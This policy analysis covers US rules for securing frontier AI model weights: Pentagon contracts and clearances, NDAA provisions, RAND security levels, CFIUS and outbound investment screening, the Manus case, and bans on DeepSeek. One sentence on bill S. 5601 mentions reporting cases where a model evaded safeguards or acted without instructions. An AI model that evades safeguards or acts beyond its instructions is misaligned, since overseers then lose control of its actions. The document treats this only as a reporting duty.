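Anthropic went through this process while placing the same limits on military use that the Pentagon later objected to. DCSA granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 the government also authorised Claude under FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest cloud-security approvals for unclassified information. A month later the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

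The clearance protects classified information and the people, rooms and computers that handle it. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. A copy on a classified network gets that network's protection, but the Claude weights on commercial servers and the cluster training the next model do not. The cloud approvals cover a service that runs Claude, but mainly to protect the data that agencies put into it. A foreign intelligence service that wants the model's abilities can try to steal a commercial copy instead of the classified one.

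Google, OpenAI and xAI have contracts similar to Anthropic's. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with all four companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). When it announced OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, it had committed just under $2 million of that maximum.

In May 2026, after its relationship with Anthropic had broken down, the Pentagon agreed with eight other companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reflection is a start-up that builds open-weight models, and Nvidia publishes many of its own. Published weights don't need protection against theft, but the Pentagon still has to prevent tampering with the copies it uses.

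### A security rule for weights and methods

Congress tried to extend protection beyond classified material in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The section requires the defence secretary to develop a physical and cyber security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires. It covers source code, model weights, training data, evaluation software and "details of any methods and algorithms" used in development (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must address insider threats, theft, tampering and poisoned training data.

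The secretary must then change the defence procurement rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI have to follow the framework. Requirements must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. For the most capable systems, the strictest tier must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". "National security systems" is the government's term for systems used in intelligence, military command and similar work.

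Whether this would protect a laboratory's commercial servers depends on how the Pentagon reads "acquired". The definition includes "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle" of an acquired system. If a developer makes a military model by fine-tuning a commercial one, the commercial weights were involved in its development, so on that reading the developer would have to protect them wherever it kept them. But section 1513 also requires the rules to be "narrowly tailored" to the technology a contractor handles, and a developer could argue that this limits the rules to the military version. The section probably does not cover a new model that the Pentagon has not bought, although it may cover the training methods that model shares with an older one it has bought.

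Congress also required the secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It set no deadline for the framework. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the only date set was 16 June 2026, when the Pentagon's progress update to Congress was due.

### The paused certification scheme

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework, and it has suspended much of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the scheme Congress wanted it to build on. CMMC checks whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information. Level 1 requires 15 basic safeguards. Level 2 requires the 110 controls in NIST Special Publication 800-171, a federal security standard, and Level 3 adds 24 more to protect against advanced attackers. A laboratory's commercial model weights are not normally government information,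 so even a fully working CMMC would not protect them until the Pentagon extended it.

From 10 November 2026, many contractors would have needed an outside assessor to confirm that they met Level 2. The Pentagon suspended this requirement on 13 July, saying that compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. Contractors must still follow the underlying controls and assess themselves. A task force proposed short- and medium-term changes in October (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)), but the pause was still in force in late November.

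The Pentagon's reason for the pause is a good one for small suppliers but a poor one for delaying rules for frontier developers. The head of a five-person company told a House hearing on 18 November that preparing for and passing a Level 2 assessment would cost just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Frontier developers spend far more than that on a single training run. Section 1513 requires building on existing schemes only "to the maximum extent feasible", so the Pentagon could write rules for a handful of laboratories first.

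The Department of Defense could also put security terms into individual contracts now. Program managers may still require extra protections where the law allows, according to the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). This may be the better route for some laboratories anyway. OpenAI's 2025 deal, for example, was an "other transaction agreement", to which the ordinary procurement rules do not automatically apply.

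Two other sections of the act set firmer deadlines. Section 1512 required a security policy for the Pentagon's own AI within 180 days and a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1533 sets a deadline of June 2027 for a framework, including security requirements, for assessing the models the Pentagon buys, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

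### What Congress might add

The House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 act contain only modest additions. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a House provision for a team to clear the backlog of unfinished changes to the defence procurement rules. This could help section 1513, which depends on such a change. Another provision would stop contractors from using government data to train commercial models. Representative Ronny Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposes guidance on insider threats at AI contractors, but states that no contractor would have to follow it. As of 17 November, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass the final act, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026).

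Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a stronger bill, S. 5601, on 29 September. It drew wider attention in October, when Banks also wrote to the Pentagon about insider threats. It would apply to companies that have or seek at least $100 million in defence AI contracts, if they or the maker of the model they use spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years (The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026)).

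These companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, who can access the weights and how they prevent theft, and certify every 90 days that the information is still correct. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights. Vincent adds that they would have to report cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted without instructions.

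The bill would use contracts to obtain much of what the 2023 reporting order sought. But it would not set a minimum level of security, and its guidance on insider threats would be voluntary. A contractor could truthfully report weak protection every 90 days without breaking the rule, though it might lose the next contract. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

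### How contract rules compare with RAND's levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposes a way to describe how well a laboratory protects its weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal or misuse weights, including bribing an employee and compromising a chip supplier, and defines five security levels by the attackers a laboratory could probably stop. The last column of the table can only roughly compare these levels with contract rules, because CMMC lists controls, whereas RAND's levels are based on attackers.

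| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' rough resources | Nearest contract rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days and up to $1,000 | CMMC Level 1 |
| SL2 | A capable professional looking for easy targets | Weeks and up to $10,000 | CMMC Level 2 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Months and up to $1 million | CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | A year and up to $10 million | The strictest tier of section 1513 |
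| SL5 | Those services' highest-priority operations | Years and up to $1 billion | None |

Contract rules could plausibly require SL3 soon. Section 1513 gives the Pentagon authority to aim for SL4, since national security systems are built to resist foreign intelligence services. RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that laboratories would need the government's help to reach it.

The security that companies claim to have is well below SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its protections covered most non-state attackers but not the most sophisticated insiders or determined state operations. That is slightly below SL3, which includes insiders. xAI claimed in August 2025 that it could keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its most important model information, which is also close to SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels and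 recommends higher ones as models become more dangerous, but it does not show which level the company has reached. No laboratory appears to have publicly claimed SL4 for its commercial weights.

The higher security levels are hard to combine with a mass-market product, because a commercial model has to serve millions of customers over the internet and cannot be cut off from it as a classified system can. RAND advises keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems, limiting how many people can access them and hardening every connection to the outside. A laboratory can do this and still sell access to the model, but each additional data centre holds another copy of the weights to guard, and researchers work more slowly when they cannot handle the weights directly.

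### Who and what the contracts miss

A developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon would have no duties under section 1513 or S. 5601. This might be a new company whose investors see no need for military customers, or an established one that the government has stopped working with. If section 1513's rules had been in force when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, they might have stopped covering Anthropic, which developed Mythos, within months. A large developer could also give up defence work if it found the terms too costly, because a contract capped at $200 million is small compared with its revenue.

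Civilian contracts do not fill the gap. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has a clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies only where government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The same month, the Pentagon issued contract language requiring "unbiased AI" and giving contractors 15 business days to answer a complaint about their model's output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Neither is mainly about protecting weights. But the Pentagon's language suggests that the delay over section 1513 partly reflects priorities, because officials can write AI terms when the administration wants them.

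Clearances also conflict with how laboratories recruit, because only US citizens can hold one. A foreigner with rare skills may get a limited access authorisation, but it does not cover Top Secret information. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A laboratory can manage a small cleared team beside a large uncleared one, but if it required clearances for everyone who works on its main model, it would lose many of the people who built it, perhaps to foreign competitors.

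Citizenship is also a crude test of loyalty. In his October letter, Banks cited a former Google engineer convicted in January of stealing AI secrets to benefit businesses in China, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Yet Jack Teixeira, the airman behind the 2023 leaks, was an American with a Top Secret clearance. Restricting and recording access to the weights would help against both foreign and American insiders. RAND wants few people to have such access, so a laboratory could vet those people intensively and leave most of its foreign researchers alone.

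### Why use contracts at all

The main advantage of contracts is that the company agrees to the terms, so the Pentagon does not have to argue that sending a reply is an export or that a safety test helps defence production. Congress has also expressly told the Pentagon to write the rules, so a legal challenge would be harder than one against the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

The False Claims Act also lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that lies about compliance, and employees who expose the lie can share the money. In 2025 the contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle such a case. It had scored its own cyber security at 104 out of a possible 110, and an outside consultant later scored it at minus 142. The case shows that self-assessments may be unreliable, but also that contractors take a financial risk if they falsify them.

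Government contracts can also help laboratories that want to restrict sensitive jobs to citizens. American law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over permanent residents and refugees when they hire, unless a law or government contract requires the preference. A laboratory that imposed the restriction on its own initiative could face a discrimination claim, but it would have a defence if a contract required it.

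Once some of a laboratory's staff hold clearances, officials can also tell them what the government knows about foreign spies, such as which group is trying to break in and how, if the information relates to their work. Running two security systems for closely related models is awkward, so some of the security improvements made for defence contracts would probably reach commercial versions too. Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's rules to influence security standards across the AI market.

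### Proposals for mandatory clearances

Some people think voluntary contracts are far too weak to secure future models. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the leading laboratories could not stop Chinese espionage and that the government would have to take charge of their security. He wanted strict vetting and clearances for researchers, offices built to the same standard as rooms for handling secret intelligence, and computing clusters cut off from the internet. His argument depends on how much a rival would gain from a theft. If a stolen model could do the work of thousands of AI researchers, a rival might catch up in weeks, and a company has little reason to pay the full cost of preventing that.

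Existing law does not allow the government to require security clearances for most laboratory staff, because the clearance system covers people who need classified information and most of them do not. The bill before Congress that comes closest to doing so, the American AI Security Act of November 2026, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release but would not require developers' staff to get clearances, as described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

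Mandatory clearances would also give the executive great power over who may work on AI. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have rarely questioned the reasons for refusing a clearance. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. If every frontier researcher needed a clearance, a similar order could stop a laboratory's work, and staff would have good reason not to criticise the government or report its mistakes.

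Congress could require vetting without requiring security clearances. Under a 2002 law, anyone who handles certain dangerous pathogens, even in a private laboratory, must first pass an FBI check. The law excludes people with serious criminal records and most nationals of countries that sponsor terrorism, but many foreign scientists pass. A similar check for people who can copy frontier weights, combined with a minimum security standard for the weights, would cover developers that avoid defence work. People who failed the check would need a way to appeal to an independent body, and the rules would have to apply to every copy of the weights, including those at cloud companies.

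## Screening foreign investment in AI developers

Investors, like staff, may get access to an AI developer's models. A large investor may ask for a board seat, technical briefings or a say in choosing partners. If the investor is foreign, CFIUS, a committee of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review the deal. Its power over minority investors depends largely on whether the developer makes something on an export-control list, and in November 2026 the government took model weights off that list.

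### How CFIUS decides

Suppose a fund owned by a Gulf government wants to buy 4 per cent of a Californian developer and send an observer to its board meetings. CFIUS first asks whether the investor is a foreign person. The fund is one, because the term covers foreign governments and companies and any American company they control.

CFIUS then asks what the investor will get. It can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of a US business, meaning the power to decide important matters such as selling the company. An observer and 4 per cent of the shares do not amount to control. But CFIUS can also review a smaller stake if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and if the investor gains at least one of three things:

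- a board seat, or the right to observe the board or nominate a member;
- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares;
- access to non-public technical information about critical technology or infrastructure.

The fund's observer meets the first condition, so CFIUS has jurisdiction if the developer is the right kind of business. If the fund gave up the observer and took only a share of the profits, CFIUS would not have jurisdiction, even if the fund paid billions. Certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from review of their minority stakes.

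Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file when an investor in which a foreign government holds at least 49 per cent buys at least 25 per cent of such a business, or when the developer would need an export licence to send its critical technology to the investor. The filing is due 30 days before closing, and the maximum penalty for not filing is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

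CFIUS can also investigate deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it considered thousands of them, looked closely at 90 and requested filings for nine, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. That July the president ordered a buyer to undo an acquisition it had made in 2020. But CFIUS reported finding only two cases in which companies had missed a mandatory filing, and it reported no penalties.

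Parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which takes longer. Officials consider the investor's intentions and abilities, the weaknesses of the business and the damage that could result. They can clear the deal, set conditions or ask the president to prohibit it. The president needs credible evidence that the foreign owner might harm national security, and courts cannot review his findings. But a federal appeals court ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that he must let the buyer see and answer the unclassified evidence.

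CFIUS handled 347 transactions in 2025, according to the National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Of these, 166 involved critical technology companies, and the president prohibited two of the 347.

### When model weights count as critical technology

*Critical technologies*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the term mainly by reference to other agencies' lists. Items on the Commerce Control List count if they are controlled for certain reasons, such as national security or regional stability. Regional stability was a reason for controlling advanced closed AI model weights under ECCN 4E091, so a company that developed such weights was a critical technology business.

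That status began when the entry took effect on 13 January 2025, four months before companies had to comply with it. It probably survived the Commerce Department's decision not to enforce the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the department told export enforcement officials not to enforce it. The CFIUS definition depends on what the list contains, regardless of enforcement.

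The entry also made filing with CFIUS mandatory for many investors, because it required a licence for every destination. Most export licence exceptions, including the one created for weights, do not exempt investors from filing. A German company that wanted an observer on the developer's board would have had to file, even though the developer could have sent the weights to a secure German data centre without a licence.

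The rule of 19 November 2026 removed the entry. The table shows how this affects a private investor from a country without an exemption if the weights had been the developer's only critical technology.

| What the investor gets | October 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the developer | CFIUS can review; filing mandatory | CFIUS can review; filing voluntary |
| A board observer | CFIUS can review; filing mandatory | CFIUS can review only if the developer qualifies in another way; filing voluntary |
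| Technical information about the weights, without board rights | CFIUS can review; filing mandatory | CFIUS probably cannot review |
| Shares without control or special rights | CFIUS cannot review | CFIUS cannot review |

Many developers qualify in another way, as sensitive data businesses. This category includes any company that holds identifiable health data on more than a million people, and the developer of a popular chatbot probably collects that much from users who ask about their illnesses. A developer that designs its own advanced chips may hold other listed technology.

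But the third row leaves a gap, because the right to technical information counts only if the information concerns critical infrastructure or is needed to make a critical technology. With weights off the list, an investor could probably negotiate access to detailed information about how the developer trains its models without giving CFIUS jurisdiction, as long as the investor stayed out of the company's decisions.

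The Treasury cannot close this gap by rewriting its regulation, because Congress put the same categories in the statute. BIS could close it with a new list entry, which would not need a worldwide licence requirement like 4E091's. If the entry required a licence only for China, Russia and similar destinations, CFIUS could again review minority investors who gained any of the three rights, but only investors from those countries would have to file because of the weights.

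An export control imposed by letter may also make a model a critical technology. The definition includes emerging technologies controlled under section 4817 of title 50, one of the two grounds in Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. If he used that provision validly, Fable and Mythos were critical technologies on that ground until he withdrew the controls. His other ground, the rule on military-intelligence users, would not have been enough, because it restricts recipients without putting the item on a list.

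One objection to counting such a letter is that Lutnick may have skipped the procedure that section 4817 requires. Another is that an investor cannot check a letter it has never seen, but this objection is weaker because the developer knows about the letter and can tell the investor. In June, whether the letter counted made little practical difference to any model that 4E091 already covered, but it would matter much more for a letter sent now.

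### Conditions on access to weights and code

If CFIUS thinks it can manage the risk, it negotiates a mitigation agreement with the parties or imposes conditions itself. For a frontier developer, an agreement could keep the investor's staff away from weights, source code and training methods, require approval before anyone copies the weights to a foreign site, and require a log of every access. CFIUS often requires a security officer it has approved, an outside auditor and prompt reports of breaches. The terms resemble those that foreign-owned contractors must accept to hold a facility clearance, but they can apply to a company with no classified work.

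The value of a security agreement with a foreign-owned company depends on how well the government can check compliance. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German, for failing to prevent or promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data. TikTok offered to let Oracle, an American software company, inspect its source code, but the government told a court in 2024 that reviewing about two billion lines would take Oracle three years. Inspecting model weights for hidden behaviour would be even harder because nobody can read them as code. Compliance with rules on who may copy the weights is easier to check.

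CFIUS is also using agreements less. It entered into them for about 7 per cent of notices in 2025, down from 23 per cent in 2022, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025* gives 12 per cent for 2025, apparently because it includes other conditions. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to avoid open-ended agreements and prefer specific steps that companies can complete by a deadline. This approach makes sense for many businesses but suits AI developers badly, because each new model creates another set of weights to protect.

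CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, but made only 40 site visits that year, about half as many as the year before. The Treasury has started a pilot scheme to speed up reviews for investors it already knows. A Gulf fund that invests often in the United States might want to join.

### Foreign money in American laboratories

Foreign investors have put billions into frontier developers since 2024, mostly through minority stakes. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 and later invested in xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund invested in xAI and Anthropic too. Japan's SoftBank held about 11 per cent of OpenAI by the end of 2025.

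No CFIUS decision on any of these investments appears to be public. The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, so it may have reviewed some of the investments without the public knowing. Some may also not have needed review.

A sale of Anthropic shares shows how a deal can stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. In March 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares, which carried no voting rights, and a company owned by Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, bought almost $500 million worth. CNBC reported that Anthropic itself had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

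By July 2025 Anthropic was seeking Gulf money directly. In a message to staff that WIRED obtained, Dario Amodei said he wanted purely financial investment, but acknowledged that an investor who might fund the next round could gain some influence without any formal rights. CFIUS's tests do not cover this kind of influence well, since an investor that supplies a tenth of a company's capital may have influence even without a board observer.

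The clearest public example is Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips that also trains models. The Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to buy a stake, and the two companies filed with CFIUS. They then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it. But the change did not address G42's power as a customer, which had provided 87 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024.

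Chinese investment is harder to trace. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that wealthy Chinese investors had bought stakes in xAI through intermediary funds that hid their identities. If the investors gained no control or special rights, CFIUS probably had no jurisdiction over the purchases. Chinese investors still made 38 CFIUS filings across all industries in 2025, the second most of any country, according to Mondaq.

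### American money in Chinese laboratories

CFIUS does not review American investment abroad, but a separate Treasury rule, 31 CFR part 850, has restricted some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies since 2 January 2025. The Treasury does not review deals case by case, so American investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, requires notice to the Treasury or is outside the rule.

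| What the Chinese company develops | Rule for the American investor |
|---|---|
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequences | Investment prohibited |
| An AI system designed only for, or that the company intends for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Investment prohibited, whatever the computation |
| Another AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notice within 30 days after closing |
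| Another AI system intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notice within 30 days after closing |

The main limit is a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations in 4E091, but it is still high enough to miss some strong models. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is:

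6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An American fund could therefore have invested in DeepSeek at that point and notified the Treasury afterwards, unless the company was building a larger model or meant its models for a prohibited use. DeepSeek relied on money from its parent, a Chinese hedge fund. A company funded this way does not need the American capital that the rule blocks, but the rule also denies it American investors' advice and contacts.

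The rule originally rested on President Biden's Executive Order 14105 and emergency-powers law. Congress gave it a firmer basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defence authorisation act of December 2025. The new law extends the restrictions to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro government in Venezuela, and adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons technology. The Treasury has 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to write new regulations, which could lower or replace the compute threshold.

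### How allied countries screen

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers some deals that CFIUS cannot review. It applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones, and lets the government review the purchase or licensing of an asset even when no stake in a company changes hands. In July 2022 ministers used that power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could probably block a licence to use model weights in the same way, because the Act covers software and other valuable information.

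The Act's mandatory filing duty is narrower, applying when a buyer acquires more than 25 per cent of a company in one of 17 sectors. AI is one of them, but the 2021 regulations limit that sector to AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics or for cybersecurity. Because the rule depends partly on use, a developer of general-purpose models would have to decide whether its cybersecurity work brings it under the duty. The government can still review smaller deals and deals outside these sectors if the buyer gains material influence.

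In the European Union, national governments decide whether to block a foreign investment, and the European Commission can only give its opinion. The Council and Parliament agreed in December 2025 on a revised screening regulation that requires every member state to have a screening system that covers AI and other sensitive technologies. The regulation also covers purchases that a non-EU investor makes through an EU subsidiary, which the earlier regulation generally left out.

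Japan sets a much lower threshold. Foreign investors in designated industries, which include much of the software sector, must notify the government before buying 1 per cent of a listed company or any shares in an unlisted one, whether from an existing owner or from the company itself. Many are exempt if they promise to stay off the board and away from secret technology. The US rules apply only once an investor gains particular rights, so the Japanese approach would catch more early investments in a small laboratory, but it would also create more paperwork.

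None of these three systems makes review of an AI developer depend on whether its weights are export-controlled, so a change like the American one of November 2026 would affect them less.

### China and the Manus deal

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. Its Chinese founders moved the business to Singapore after Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in 2025. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move let its parent company get around the American limits on investing in Chinese AI. Semafor reported in May 2025 that the Treasury was looking into Benchmark's investment. The compute thresholds in the American rules were awkward to apply to Manus because it relied heavily on models that other companies had trained.

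Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. CFIUS had no role because the buyer was American, but several Chinese agencies began reviewing the deal in January, and in March they barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to cancel it. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", the Associated Press reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

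China claimed jurisdiction because the technology came from China, although Manus was now based in Singapore. Accounts differ on how much of the company remained in China. China Money Network writes that Manus closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff, while Thubron, in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns*, says that its parent kept engineering teams in Beijing and Wuhan. If the teams stayed, China's claim looks much like an American claim over a US business with a foreign parent. If they left, China was asserting a lasting interest in technology because Chinese engineers once built it there, which goes further than CFIUS can.

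By June Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again and some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)). Some observers had doubted that anyone could undo a completed deal, but China had more leverage than a typical regulator because it could keep the founders in the country.

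The order could return Manus but not everything Meta's engineers had learned from it. Meta had already put Manus's technology into some of its own products. An American order to sell a stake in a frontier developer would have the same weakness, because selling the stake would not erase copies of the weights or knowledge of how the developer trained them. This is the best argument for mandatory filing before a deal closes, which American law now requires less often for frontier developers.

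Chinese founders may also have learned from the case to choose their investors early. Duncan Clark, an adviser to technology companies, said they would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. The same article reports that China now requires approval for American investment in ByteDance and the model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun. An American fund that wants to invest in Moonshot may therefore need to satisfy both governments, since each is trying to keep the other from gaining an advantage.

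### Risks that do not come from the investor

Screening can keep a foreign shareholder away from a model's weights, but it cannot make the model safer. CFIUS may impose conditions only to address national security risks that arise from the transaction. If a Gulf fund took a 4 per cent stake in a developer, for example, CFIUS could require the developer to keep weights away from the fund's engineers. But it could not use the stake to demand tests for biological weapons knowledge, because the model would pose that danger whoever owned the shares.

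Some conditions that CFIUS places on foreign investments would also reduce other risks. For example, a developer that logs every access to its model weights for CFIUS's auditor is better protected against a dishonest American employee. But the developer might end those duties by buying out the foreign investor, and a competitor with only American shareholders would never have had them. Such a competitor could train the most capable model in the country and guard it poorly, and CFIUS would have no foreign investment to review.

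Tighter screening can also weaken security. A laboratory that loses a foreign investor may find American money instead, or it may spend less on protecting its models. The investor may put its money into a developer in another country, where the US government has no say over who gets access to the weights. Passive stakes are often a reasonable compromise, provided the investor stays passive. CFIUS can check that only if it has jurisdiction, and its jurisdiction over technical access now depends on BIS putting model weights back on the export control list.

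## Keeping out models from foreign adversaries

Investment screening limits what foreigners can learn from American developers, but Americans also use models that foreigners make. In October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and cheaper to use than closed American ones.

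The US government can keep a foreign adversary's model off official devices, exclude it from government systems and contracts, or ban it from the whole US market. Each of these measures has its own legal basis.

| Level of exclusion | Who decides | Main legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official devices | Each agency or state | Authority over its own computers | Many bans on DeepSeek |
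| Government systems and contracts | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018; section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 | Orders against DeepSeek; a wider ban at the Pentagon |
| The whole market | The Commerce Department | Executive Order 13873 and 15 CFR part 791 | No ban on any Chinese model |

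### Bans on official devices

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and officials began blocking it within days. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking it on 28 January, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The governor of Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, followed by the governors of New York on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February. These agencies and governors didn't need a new statute, because an employer can decide what its staff run on its computers.

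Other governments acted at about the same time.

| Place | Date | Legal basis | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | EU data protection law | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025, widened on 3 February | Government rules on products that endanger cybersecurity | Public bodies may not use DeepSeek |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | A direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework | Federal agencies had to remove and block DeepSeek's products |
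| South Korea | February 2025 | Ministries' authority over their own computers | The foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | The privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended |

South Korea let downloads of the DeepSeek app resume on 28 April 2025. The other measures appear to remain in force. Only the two privacy regulators restricted the public's access to a service, and neither stopped companies from running DeepSeek's weights on their own servers.

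### Exclusion from government systems and contracts

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) lets officials exclude a supplier from many agencies at once. A council of agencies investigates the supplier and sends a recommendation to the three officials who can issue orders, one each for civilian, defence and intelligence systems. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and can challenge an order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* describes this procedure and its first use, against a Swiss cybersecurity company in September 2025.

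Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order 26 June. Civilian agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. They could request exceptions within 60 days of the signing, so that period ended about four weeks before DHS published the order on 20 October.

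The DHS order also covers outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Suppose a contractor has sold an agency a help-desk chatbot built on a fine-tuned DeepSeek model running on a server in Virginia. The agency must remove the chatbot even though no data goes to China. Under the usual contract clauses, the contractor must also check its own and its subcontractors' products and report any DeepSeek technology within three business days of finding it (The Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026). But if the contractor rebuilds the chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen, the order no longer applies, because it names only DeepSeek and its affiliates.

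The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence issued parallel orders without publishing their reasons. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the civilian order is broader because it also covers products built on DeepSeek.

In section 1532 of the defence act signed on 18 December 2025, Congress barred the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, such as for research or counterterrorism.

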